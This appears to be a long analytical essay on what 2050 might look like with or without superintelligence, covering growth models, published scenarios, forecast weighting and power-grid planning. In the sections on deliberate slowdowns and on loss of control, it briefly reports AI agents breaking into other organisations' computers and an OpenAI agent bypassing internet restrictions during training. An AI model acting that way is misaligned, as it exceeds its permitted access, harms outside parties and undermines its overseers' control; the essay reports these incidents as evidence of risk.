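The forecaster initially thinks AI will most likely meet no lasting obstacle. Supposing that superintelligence never came, the forecaster lowers the probability of no lasting obstacle to 9% and raises the probability of war or disaster from 10% to 16%. A pension fund that plans for "no superintelligence" by copying the official baseline leaves out these changes. The exact probabilities matter less than the fact that different obstacles imply very different worlds.

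### A technical limit or a shortage

A technical limit is the obstacle that would change the baseline least. In this scenario, today's methods lack something that nobody finds by 2050, and companies spend the intervening years making existing systems cheaper and fitting them into ordinary work. Investors who paid for huge data centres might lose a great deal of money, which could cause a recession, but steady growth over 24 years would matter much more. *AI as Normal Technology* should be most accurate in this scenario. Income would be somewhat above the baseline, and there would be no particular reason to expect trade, population or politics to depart from their trends.

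A shortage of chips or electricity would be harder on people outside the AI industry. If AI companies bid up the price of electricity for years, households and factories would pay more, and utilities might keep old gas and coal plants running. The best AI could be extremely capable but so expensive that only armies, banks and drug companies used it.

Still, such a shortage would have to last for decades. In a discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a defender of that claim argued that AGI can't speed up construction of the chip factories and power plants that must be built before it can exist. The defender accepted that weaker AI could help, but saw little reason in experience so far to expect a huge increase in construction. A critic replied that AI would speed up research and other useful work for years before it reached such a high bar. Both points are reasonable,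 but the argument was about 2043. The seven extra years favor the critic's point, since a country can build many power stations by 2050 without any help from AI. A shortage that lasted that long would more likely result from something else, such as a blockade of Taiwan or a long economic slump.

### A deliberate slowdown

In 2026 the leading AI companies voluntarily slowed down several times, though only briefly, which would have sounded fanciful until recently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training. Both companies had found their AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers.

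On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Later that month, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

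To push superintelligence from 2035 to beyond 2050, a slowdown has to last more than 15 years and bind every company and country that could build it. Even the AI Futures Project's plan would delay it only to about 2040 if safety research succeeded. Political support for a slowdown is also mixed. In February, Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). On 29 September, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). That day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit the speed of AI development.

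So deliberate slowing is possible, but these events are much better evidence for short pauses than for a long one. A long pause would need institutions that don't exist today, with inspectors watching chip factories and data centres in rival countries much as they now watch nuclear material. Income in 2050 might still be well above the baseline, because AI below the permitted limit could spread freely. The pause could also be fragile, because people would probably know roughly how to build a superintelligence. If one government withdrew in 2049, this description of 2050 could be out of date within a few years.

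### War or another disaster

Of the obstacles to superintelligence, war would leave the world of 2050 furthest below the baseline, because a war destructive enough to stop AI research for decades would also wreck much of the economy. A smaller war might speed up AI research, since governments at war spend heavily on new weapons. The Second World War sped up work on both computers and the atomic bomb. To prevent superintelligence until 2050, a war would probably have to destroy most advanced chip production or leave countries too poor to rebuild it.

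In October 2025, 99 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024) gave a 5% chance that the world would reach 2050 with neither AGI nor a major global conflict. The share of worlds without AGI that would have a major conflict depends on how likely the forecasters thought those worlds were. If they gave them a 10% chance, half would have a major conflict. If they gave them 15%, two-thirds would. The forecast doesn't show that war would be what prevented AGI, because 24 years is long enough for a major war to happen for unrelated reasons. It also can't sensibly be combined with the Forecasting Research Institute panel's implied 60% chance of no AGI by 2050, since that would put the chance of a major conflict in worlds without AGI above 90%.

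### Three published pictures of 2050

BCG's scenarios are the most detailed recent attempt. Lang and colleagues began with more than a hundred long-running trends, kept 20, and worked out several possible endpoints for those that seemed uncertain. They then combined compatible endpoints into four futures and put numbers on 20 indicators. They did not choose the four futures based on how likely they were.

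| Scenario | World growth a year | World output in 2050 (2025 = 1) | What shapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Abundance | 5.0% | 3.4 | AI boom under a global treaty |
| Digital Darwinism | 4.0% | 2.7 | AI boom with weak governments |
| Climate Coalition | 2.5% | 1.9 | Countries put resilience before growth |
| Battling Blocs | 1.8% | 1.6 | Rival blocs cut trade and rearm |

The 5% growth in AI Abundance is higher than any 25-year average in BCG's own chart, which goes back to 1850 and peaks at 4.8% after the Second World War, although BCG describes the path to 2050 as "not far beyond historical norms". Population growth also contributed much more to the postwar boom than it would to growth in AI Abundance. After allowing for the UN's population projection, income per head grows by about 4.3% a year in AI Abundance, two standard deviations above Christensen and colleagues' median. In Digital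 Darwinism it grows by about 3.4% a year, a little over one standard deviation above the median. Averages over 25 years vary more than the 90-year averages that Christensen and colleagues estimated, so these growth rates are somewhat less extreme than they look. Even so, most economists would find the growth in half of BCG's scenarios startling.

Superintelligence appears only in a chapter on shocks. Lang and colleagues call it the "Singularity", class it as a "black swan" along with a war in space, and advise leaders to be aware of such events but not to plan for them. BCG says in its summary that a radically different future is possible but not the most likely course. That might be right, but something that is "not the most likely" could still have a chance of up to about 50%, so the description is a poor reason to leave it out of a plan.

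Leaving it out also makes the scenarios harder to believe. In AI Abundance, companies run entirely by AI agents compete with ordinary ones, general-purpose robots arrive in 2041, and AI makes major discoveries in energy and materials. Yet AI never speeds up AI research enough to produce a superintelligence. A 2035 treaty, signed after cyberattacks that affect more than a billion people, could have explained this because it opens the largest models to audits, but in BCG's scenario the treaty leads to faster progress. Digital Darwinism has no effective regulation, so only a technical limit or a shortage could explain why superintelligence is missing, and a shortage is hard to reconcile with an AI boom.

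The absence of superintelligence is more plausible in Battling Blocs. World defence spending rises from 2.4% of output to 7%, above the Cold War peak of 6.2%, and rival blocs keep critical resources to themselves. Such a world could plausibly run short of advanced chips, but the blocs could also race to build superintelligence for their armies.

A more direct approach is to suppose from the start that advanced AI doesn't arrive. *Looking ahead to 2050* (steven0461, 2022), an entry in a Metaculus essay contest, does this, and its subtitle specifies scenarios "without transformative AI". This condition is stricter than the absence of superintelligence, because it would probably also rule out AI Abundance, where AI transforms the economy without greatly exceeding the best humans at everything. It still allows for strange futures. The essay's tags include genetic engineering, mind uploading and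 Dyson spheres (hypothetical structures for capturing a star's energy). The essay dates from October 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so it couldn't take into account how quickly chatbots would spread.

The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, assumed instead that AGI would change the world of work from the 2030s. In its scenarios, the outcome depends largely on what governments do beforehand. In one, they anticipate the change and phase in basic incomes, so people can stop organising their lives around employment. In another, they have no strategy, unemployment soars, and by 2050 militias and organised crime share power with states. *Three Alternative Scenarios of Work/Technology 2050* (2016), an early draft, explains that the organisers surveyed experts around the world with an online version of the Delphi method, drafted the scenarios, asked for comments,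 and planned national workshops to discuss what governments should do.

The remaining scenario is a mixture, which the final version, The Millennium Project's *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018), describes at length. Its workforce of 6 billion consists of 2 billion employees, 2 billion self-employed people, 1 billion people in the informal economy and 1 billion who are unemployed or between jobs. Such numbers are best read as illustrations. In the draft, bioterrorists had killed over 2 million people in the previous 20 years, and in the final version they had killed at least 25 million. The scenario also has 2.6 billion people over 65 in 2050, while the UN doesn't expect that age group to reach even 2.2 billion until the late 2070s. Only a large and early breakthrough in extending life could account for the difference.

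The scenario's treatment of superintelligence is odd for the same reason as BCG's. Its AGI rewrites its own code and becomes smarter every day, but in 2050, more than a decade after the AGI appeared, people still fear superintelligence as something yet to come. The Millennium Project explains that machines replaced fewer workers than expected because unions pushed for designs that assist people and the unemployed couldn't afford much of what the machines produced. Those are reasons for automation to be slow, but they would hardly stop a machine that improves itself daily from overtaking the people who built it.

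## How would 2050 differ if superintelligence came first?

If superintelligence arrives in 2030, the world has twenty years to change before 2050. If it arrives in 2038, the world has twelve years, and if it arrives in 2048, only two. The table shows how this could affect US income per head. It assumes that income grows from $70,000 by 1.5% a year until superintelligence arrives, then switches at once to a faster rate. Without superintelligence, income would reach about $100,000 by 2050.

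| Arrival | Then 3.5% a year | Then 15% a year | Then 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $148,000 | $1.2 million | $14 million |
| 2038 | $126,000 | $450,000 | $1.9 million |
| 2048 | $104,000 | $128,000 | $164,000 |

The 3.5% is what economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey forecast if AI progress is rapid. The 15% comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), an Anthropic Institute working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues. US growth reaches that rate in 2030 in the paper's most extreme scenario. The 30% is the threshold for "explosive" growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023).

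Over twenty years, growth of 2.5% a year multiplies output by 1.6, 3.5% by 2.0, 15% by 16 and 30% by 190. Growth of 32% would multiply it by about 260, so two percentage points matter a great deal at the top of the range. Korinek and colleagues also give a figure of 32%, but it is the amount by which output in 2030 exceeds what it would have been without AI. Anyone who read it as a yearly rate over twenty years would mistake a gain of about a third for a 260-fold increase.

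Growth would probably not jump at once. If companies needed five years to build enough robots and power stations, a 2048 arrival would leave income in 2050 at its baseline. If growth then rose to 30% a year, a 2030 arrival would bring income in 2050 to about $4 million, compared with $14 million without the delay.

The world would also be different if superintelligence arrived later. Toby Ord points out that in 2028 the US president and the leading AI companies would probably be the same as today. By 2035, a crash might have bankrupted the companies that spent most heavily. New methods might have replaced today's language models, which didn't exist nine years ago. China might have its own advanced chip industry, because American export controls gave it a reason to build one. Unemployment might have passed 10%, and voters might want much stricter laws. By 2048, there would have been another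 thirteen years of change, so scenarios based on today's companies and governments are a poor guide to a late arrival.

### How growth could accelerate

People can use what the economy produces to build more factories, but not to produce more workers. Extra machines are eventually of little use without people to run them. AI that could do all human work would remove this limit, because companies could spend their profits on more AI workers, whose output would pay for still more.

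Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show this with a very simple economy in which machines can replace people completely:

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

Output *Y* comes from *K* machines, which each produce *A*, and *L* workers, who each produce *B*. If people reinvest a share *s* of output and a share *d* of the machines wears out each year, the number of machines eventually grows at a rate of about *sA* − *d* a year. For example, if a machine produces 80% of its own cost in a year, people reinvest half of output, and a tenth of the machines wear out, the number of machines eventually grows by about 30% a year. If the machines also get better, *A* rises and growth speeds up.

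The cost of an AI worker is therefore crucial. Erdil and Besiroglu started from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 2023 prices, computing and electricity for a comparable AI would cost about $15,000. They calculated that output could then grow by 30% a year, even without technological progress, if people saved at least 20% of their income. With a higher estimate of the brain's calculations, the AI would cost $150,000, and even saving all income would only just be enough for that growth. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years. At that pace, the $150,000 AI would cost about $22,000 in 2030 and $2,300 in 2038, so a later arrival could bring faster growth afterward. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies, which most physical work would need.

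Faster research would add to this. New ideas become harder to find, and Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research spending eventually raises productivity by only about 25%. But if doubling all the machines doubles output, doubling both machines and research spending eventually multiplies output by about 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. The economy then has more than twice as much to reinvest, so its next doubling takes less time. Growth keeps accelerating as long as doubling the machines alone multiplies output by more than 1.6.

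Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not be. Superintelligence is defined by cognitive tasks, so it could take over research well before there were enough robots to run the factories.

AI that helps design better AI would create a second feedback loop, which could slow if researchers ran short of data or of computing power for experiments, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that AI must also become cheaper to run. Otherwise, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and making each one smarter isn't enough to keep progress accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that most technologies have some kind of feedback loop, and few have led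 to explosive growth.

### What could hold growth back

An economy can be held up by its weak links, the tasks that stay slow while everything else speeds up. A hospital with instant diagnoses still needs someone to calm a confused patient at night. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks make up a share *s* of the economy, output rises by a factor of

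(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

where *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They use a value of 0.3 and assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in all of it would then raise output by only 18%. With a *σ* of 0.5, output would rise by 50%, and with 0.75 it would more than triple.

The 18% gain depends on nothing else changing. Erdil and Besiroglu's version of the formula lets workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks, which raises the gain to about 78% with a *σ* of 0.3. If AI took over 95% of the economy, output would grow to about 72 times its original level instead of less than four times. The larger figures assume that a displaced accountant can become a good nurse or electrician, which would take years of training at best.

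Jones and Tonetti's full simulations do let workers move. If machines improve at the rate they have across American business since 1950, income in 2060 is only 13% above its trend. If all machines improve as quickly as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. That simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, faster than the US economy has averaged, so its dates are probably too early.

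Neither simulation describes superintelligence, because both base the speed of machine improvement on the past. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's argument but expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes, and so still expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. The weak-link models are good evidence that automating *most* tasks might change growth surprisingly little, but they can't show how long a superintelligence would take to automate the rest.

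Physical work is the most obvious candidate for a lasting weak link. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, but faster research raises labour productivity by less than 1% because research still depends on physical tasks. The scenario stops at 2030 largely because their model doesn't include rapid progress in robotics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that physical tasks could keep people in work indefinitely, but it assumes that some of these tasks are bottlenecks. A superintelligence might be able to design robots for nearly all of them if it arrived twenty years before 2050, but two years would hardly be enough to build the factories.

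The need to check the machines' work could also limit growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human verification limits growth more than the cost of automation does, and that unchecked work can do hidden damage. People may also prefer other people for some jobs, just as they still pay to watch human chess players. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a pessimistic case in which people insist on humans for a quarter of all tasks. Output still rises eightfold, or about 11% a year over twenty years.

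Companies would also have to build an enormous number of machines. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, so 30% would be twice China's fastest rate. Natural resources are a weaker constraint, at least at first, because they account for less than 5% of income. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, with a resource share of 5%, technological progress of 1% a year would eventually make output grow by 20% a year.

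Regulation could delay growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could prevent it for decades. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines, yet people smuggled out both. The bans were meant to stop machines from spreading to other countries, so their failure is weaker evidence about whether a government could slow the use of machines at home. A twenty-year delay would also matter far more for 2050 than for 2100.

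Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to stop explosive growth. Yet they put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, if AGI arrives this century. Several weak objections can add up. Suppose five have a 15% chance each of being right and the other four have a 5% chance each. If they were independent, the chance that all nine were wrong would be 36%. It would be higher if the objections tended to be right or wrong together, as Erdil and Besiroglu think they do. The chance of explosive growth before 2050 must be lower than their figure for the whole century, unless AGI is much more likely to come early than late.

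### Abundance, concentrated power, catastrophe or a slow transition

Explosive growth wouldn't necessarily make most people rich. Total wages equal output multiplied by labour's share of it, and Trammell and Korinek expect that share to fall towards zero if machines can replace people generally. If output grows 16-fold while labour's share falls from 60% to 10%, total wages grow about 2.7-fold. If the share falls to 2% instead, total wages fall by almost half. Trammell and Korinek think wages would rise if people remained even slightly better suited than robots to some work, but could fall if companies moved equipment from human workers to robots.

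Broad abundance would therefore probably depend on who owned the machines, or on governments sharing the income from them. Wages have risen roughly in line with output since the Industrial Revolution, which is some evidence for broad abundance. But labour's share of income stayed roughly constant over that period, and full automation would change that.

The same fall in labour's share could concentrate power. Governments and companies have always needed people to work and fight for them, but the owners of superintelligent machines might not. The surveyed economists expected the richest tenth of American households to hold 80% of wealth in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, which would make wealth roughly as unequal as it was before the Second World War. The best evidence against a single winner is how close the competition has been. In late 2025 the leading American AI company was at most two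 months ahead of its rivals. But if AI made research ten times faster, a two-month lead would be worth twenty months of progress at the old pace.

People could also lose control of the machines, and human extinction is possible. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents show that the companies can't yet reliably keep their systems within limits. The break-ins are weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because those agents were nowhere near able to take over the world, and safety methods may improve before superintelligence arrives.

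Slow economic growth wouldn't make the danger small. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm. To make everyone rich, AI has to improve nearly every link in the economy, but an attacker has to break only one, for example by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory. A superintelligence that arrived in 2048 would have little time to raise incomes by 2050, but could have enough to cause a catastrophe.

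Governments might instead slow the transition by limiting the most capable systems and letting AI into the economy gradually. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a result by Acemoglu and Lensman that gradual adoption can be best for society when a technology's harms are uncertain and its users don't bear all of them. This is a reason to want a slow transition, but it doesn't make one likely, because a country or company that moves faster than its rivals could gain a great deal. The brief pauses of 2026 are only weak evidence that a long slowdown is possible.

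Even with superintelligence, 2050 might look ordinary if the transition were slow. If superintelligence arrived in 2038 and income per person then grew by 3.5% a year, it would reach $126,000 in 2050, hardly more than the $120,000 that economists expect anyway. These outcomes could also overlap or follow one another. A few people might control a very rich world, or a slow transition might end in 2049 when one government broke an agreement. People in 2050 would probably know how things had turned out if superintelligence had arrived early, but might still be deciding what to allow if it had arrived late.

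### Can anything be predicted beyond superintelligence?

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the idea that superintelligence would be a "singularity", beyond which people can't foresee events. To predict exactly what a superintelligence would do, a person would have to be at least as intelligent as it is. The usual reply is that a beginner can't predict a chess champion's moves but can predict who will win. The beginner can do this because the champion's goal is known. Nobody knows what goals a superintelligence would have or whose instructions it would follow, so the chess example supports predicting that it would be effective, but not what it would achieve.

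Economic models have a different kind of singularity, in which output becomes infinite in a finite time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that this is physically impossible, though a strong acceleration is possible. A model that predicts infinite income before 2060 can't describe the economy all the way to that point, because some physical limit must constrain growth first.

Those limits already rule some things out, whatever goals a superintelligence has. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If the economy grew by 30% a year from 2030 to 2050 and became no more energy-efficient, it would use up to 190 times as much energy, or almost 4% of that sunlight. Solar panels that converted a fifth of the light would have to cover about a fifth of the planet, an area about two-thirds the size of all its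 land. So the economy would have to use energy far more efficiently or find other large sources, or growth would fall well short of 30% for much of that time.

Things that change slowly are also fairly predictable, unless there is a catastrophe. Even a superintelligence couldn't change how many people have already been born, though it might help many more of them survive until 2050. Most of today's cities would probably still be standing. But after twenty years of 30% annual growth, machines and buildings from 2030 might make up only about half a percent of the world's capital. Central Paris could look much the same while most of the world's industry stood in places that are empty today.

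Institutions are harder to judge. Most of the possible border changes in Tetlock's study didn't happen, so political arrangements often last even when people expect trouble. They last partly because governments can defend them and partly because many people have to agree to change them. Superintelligence could remove both obstacles to change. Human tastes may be more durable. Trammell and Korinek report Korinek's conjecture that people will still want human carers, athletes and priests, and note that Americans still spend a great deal on horses even though cars replaced them long ago.

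How much we can predict about 2050 depends heavily on when superintelligence arrives. If it arrives in 2048 and doesn't cause a catastrophe, ordinary projections of population, buildings and income should still be fairly accurate in 2050. If it arrives in 2030, the physical limits still hold, but income could be anywhere from the baseline to more than a hundred times that, and population projections depend on the assumption that people still control their own future.

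## How are the possibilities combined, and how should plans use them?

A forecaster may have separate pictures of 2050 for an arrival in 2030, an arrival in 2048 and no arrival at all, and still have to give one answer to a question such as whether output will at least double by then. The answer is an average over the branches. For any outcome *O*,

*P*(*O*) = *P*(*N*) × *P*(*O* | *N*) + *P*(*A*₁) × *P*(*O* | *A*₁) + *P*(*A*₂) × *P*(*O* | *A*₂) + …

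Here *N* means no superintelligence by 2050, and each *A* is a period in which it could arrive, such as 2026–2035 or 2036–2050. The branches must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. Their probabilities come from forecasts of whether and when superintelligence will arrive, while the chance of the outcome within a branch comes from a description of the world with or without superintelligence.

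### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The example groups arrivals by their effect on output instead of by date, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Branch | Probability | Output in 2050 (today = 1) | Growth a year | Chance that output at least doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence by 2050 | 60% | 1.6 | 2.0% | 10% |
| It arrives and has modest effects | 30% | 2.3 | 3.5% | 70% |
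| It arrives and growth is explosive | 10% | 50 | 17.7% | 100% |

The chance that output at least doubles is 0.6 × 10% + 0.3 × 70% + 0.1 × 100%, or 37%.

If each branch's output figure is treated as exact, the same weights give a mean of 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 2.3 + 0.1 × 50, or 6.65 times today's output. The median is 1.6, because more than half of the probability is on the first branch. Output would have to grow by 8.2% a year to reach the mean, which is more than twice as fast as in the second branch and less than half as fast as in the third. A government that planned for the mean would therefore be preparing for a level of output far from that in any of the branches.

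Three-quarters of the mean comes from the branch with a 10% chance, which is the one people understand least. Twenty years of 30% annual growth in that branch would make output 190 times today's, which would raise the mean to about 21 and leave the median at 1.6.

The result also depends on which quantity the forecaster averages. The average growth rate across the three branches is 4.0% a year, which would multiply output by only 2.6 over 24 years. A reader told to expect 4.0% growth would therefore underestimate the forecaster's mean for output, which is 6.65 times the starting level.

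Changing the weights affects the mean and the median in different ways:

| No superintelligence | Modest effects | Explosive growth | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 5% | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 6.65 | 1.6 |
| 45% | 40% | 15% | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 16.4 | 2.3 |

Each percentage point that moves from the first branch to the third adds about 0.5 to the mean. The median doesn't move until the chance of no superintelligence falls below 50%, and then it jumps to 2.3. With real forecasts, the median would rise smoothly instead of jumping, because each branch would have its own range of outcomes. But the rough estimate of a 50% chance of superintelligence before 2050 is right at the jump, so a single median for 2050 would depend on a difference in probability that nobody can measure. Giving people the branches and their weights is safer.

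### If superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2035

The weights should change as years pass. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 40% chance by 2050 and a 15% chance by 2035, and 2035 ends without it. The early arrivals are now impossible, so the forecaster removes them and rescales the rest:

(40% − 15%) / (100% − 15%) = 29%

The chance of arrival by 2050 has fallen from 40% to 29% because only 15 years remain. The forecaster may still think arrival in any given year has become more likely, since the original figures imply a yearly chance of about 1.8% until 2035 and 2.3% afterwards.

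The forecaster couldn't have made this revision in advance, because in 2026 the 85% chance of a fall to 29% was balanced by a 15% chance of a rise to 100%.

Someone who expects early arrival has more to revise if it doesn't happen. Kokotajlo gives expert-level AI a 76% chance of arriving by January 2037 and a little under 90% by 2050. If it hadn't arrived by January 2037, his forecast for 2050 would fall to at most 58%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so if AGI hadn't arrived by 2039, the chance of it arriving by 2050 would fall to 25%.

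A later arrival would also have less time to affect output by 2050. In the invented example, if superintelligence has not arrived by 2035, reaching 50 times today's output would take growth of almost 30% a year, starting immediately. Most of the explosive branch's probability therefore depends on early arrival. Suppose the 15% chance of arrival by 2035 consists of 8 percentage points from the explosive branch and 7 from the modest one. If 2035 passes without an arrival, the explosive branch has a probability of 2%, the modest branch 27% and the remaining branch 71%. Mean output in 2050 falls from 6.65 to 2.9 times today's level, while the median stays at 1.6.

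This arithmetic assumes that the forecaster has learned nothing except that superintelligence hasn't arrived. By 2035 people will know much more. The 29% figure would be much too low if AI were then doing most AI research and improving quickly, and probably too high if progress had stopped in 2028.

### A chart without weights

In June 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, part of the US central bank, published Wynne and Derr's *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, which charts US income per head from 1870 to 2024 and continues it to 2050 along four lines. One extends the historical growth rate of 1.9% a year. Another raises that rate by 0.3 percentage points for a decade. The other two, labelled "singularity", show what might follow superintelligence. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* describes one as shooting straight up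 and the other as collapsing to zero because humans are extinct.

Wynne and Derr did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. They wrote only that there was little evidence for putting much weight on the two extreme ones, and that 0.3 percentage points of extra growth was more reasonable. That extra growth would raise income per person in 2050 by about 3%, or a few thousand dollars.

A possibility that gets "not much weight" can still matter a great deal. If the benign singularity had a 1% chance and raised income to 50 times today's level, it would add about $34,000 to mean income in 2050, roughly ten times as much as the line that Wynne and Derr prefer would add. A 1% chance of extinction would subtract only about $1,000 from the mean, since it replaces a baseline income of $100,000 with zero. Hardly anyone would call extinction less important than the benign singularity, so mean income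 is a poor guide to how much attention each line deserves.

In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, the political scientist Sean Richey objects that neither singularity line was based on a model, and calls them narrative arcs in a report that should have been about real data. He is right about the lines, which Wynne and Derr themselves label hypothetical. But economists do have models in which growth explodes, and leaving out both lines would have given those scenarios zero weight without any argument. The chart would have been more useful with even a rough range of probabilities beside each line.

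### Robust decision making

Many planners can't agree on such probabilities. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call this situation "deep uncertainty". It exists when people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely the possibilities are, or which outcomes are better. Their method, robust decision making, looks for a plan that does reasonably well in a wide range of futures, even if another plan would be better in the most likely one. It has five main steps:

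1. Use a computer to generate hundreds or even millions of possible futures.
2. Calculate each plan's regret in each future, which is how much worse it does than the best available plan would have done there.
3. Look for a plan with low regret in most of the futures, judged by the values of all the people involved.
4. Search for futures in which that plan fails, and redesign it.
5. When redesign stops helping, ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be for a different plan to be the better choice.

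People need probabilities only at the last step, and they don't have to agree on them. Each person can check whether their own estimate is above or below the threshold.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and pollution in the 21st century. They first tried 16 fixed policies, and every one failed badly in many futures. Modest policies did too little when the economy grew much faster than technology could reduce its pollution, and a crash programme wasted money when pollution would have fallen anyway. They then tried a policy that set a ten-year target and adjusted its measures each year. It did better, but a computer search found a future in which it failed. In that future, cutting pollution in poorer countries cost ten times as much as it had in the past, and governments kept to the target while those countries' economies collapsed. So they added a "safety valve"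 that relaxed the target whenever the yearly cost went above 1% of output. The resulting policy still failed, but in far fewer futures.

A known weakness of minimising the worst regret is that one extreme and very unlikely future can determine the plan. Lempert and colleagues try to avoid this by looking at the whole pattern of regret and by letting people argue about whether a troublesome future is plausible. They also accept that the method doesn't suit everyone, such as an entrepreneur who would rather risk everything for a small chance of great wealth than settle for a plan that is acceptable in every future.

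The more serious problem for superintelligence is that the computer tests a plan only against futures that someone thought to include. Lempert and colleagues suggest, as an example of a sensible limit on the range, that economic growth is unlikely to average more than 4% a year over the century. At that rate output takes 100 years to grow fiftyfold, but in the explosive branch of the invented example it grows that much by 2050. They also asked colleagues to think of surprises and tested the policy against those, and *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2006) mentions sudden changes in technology and human values. But a plan can't be called robust to superintelligence unless the analysts deliberately include superintelligence in the futures they test.

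### A power grid for 2050

Most power stations that open around 2030 will still be running in 2050, and American utilities are choosing them now without knowing how much electricity AI will need. RMI, an energy research group, gives two examples in *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand*. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy plans to build more than 5,200 megawatts of gas plants to support Meta data centres. In Georgia, regulators approved almost 10,000 megawatts of new capacity as part of a plan to meet demand that includes 15,600 megawatts from just 32 large customers. RMI compares this with the early 1970s, when many utilities expected demand to keep growing fast and committed to large nuclear plants.

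Suppose a utility can build very little, build everything that data-centre companies say they will need, or build in stages, starting with a third of the capacity and securing sites and permits for the rest. The table gives invented total costs up to 2050 in billions of dollars, including the cost of shortages, with each plan's regret in brackets.

| | Low demand | Medium demand | Very high demand |
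|---|---|---|---|
| Build little | 10 (0) | 22 (2) | 50 (17) |
| Build everything now | 30 (20) | 31 (11) | 33 (0) |
| Build in stages | 13 (3) | 20 (0) | 38 (5) |

Building in stages is the cheapest plan in only one of the three futures, but its regret never exceeds $5 billion. If low and medium demand are equally likely, it also has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of very high demand is between 4% and 74%. Two engineers who put that chance at 10% and 60% can therefore agree on this plan without resolving their disagreement about AI.

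The result depends on how quickly the utility could build the later stages. If delays raised the cost of the staged plan under very high demand from $38 billion to $48 billion, the staged plan would be best only if the chance of very high demand was between about 20% and 48%. The two engineers would then have to settle their argument before choosing a plan. Spending money to shorten construction times could be more valuable than improving the forecast.

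Real planning models give some support to the staged approach. *Long-Term Electric System Planning Under Load Uncertainty*, from EPRI, a research institute that works with the electricity industry, compares plans designed for a single level of demand with adaptive plans, which combine near-term actions with a roadmap for later changes. The adaptive plans tended to use a wider mix of sources and to build solar and short-duration batteries earlier. Flexibility doesn't always mean building less. In a set of slides, EPRI says that the risk of ending up with useless plants is a reason to wait, but that a power line that lets two regions help each other may be worth building early as insurance.

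A utility can also move some of the risk to its largest customers. Developers often don't disclose which other sites they are considering, so two utilities may both plan for the same data centre. RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty* describes special tariffs that require very large customers to make a stronger commitment before the utility builds anything for them. Speculative projects then tend to drop out, and households and other firms are less likely to pay for power plants that nobody needs.

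A utility should define its scenarios by electricity demand and treat the probability of superintelligence as only one of several things that affect it. Superintelligence might add little to demand if it designed chips that need far less power, or if companies ran it in another country. AI that never got much smarter could still use enormous amounts of electricity if everyone used it all day.

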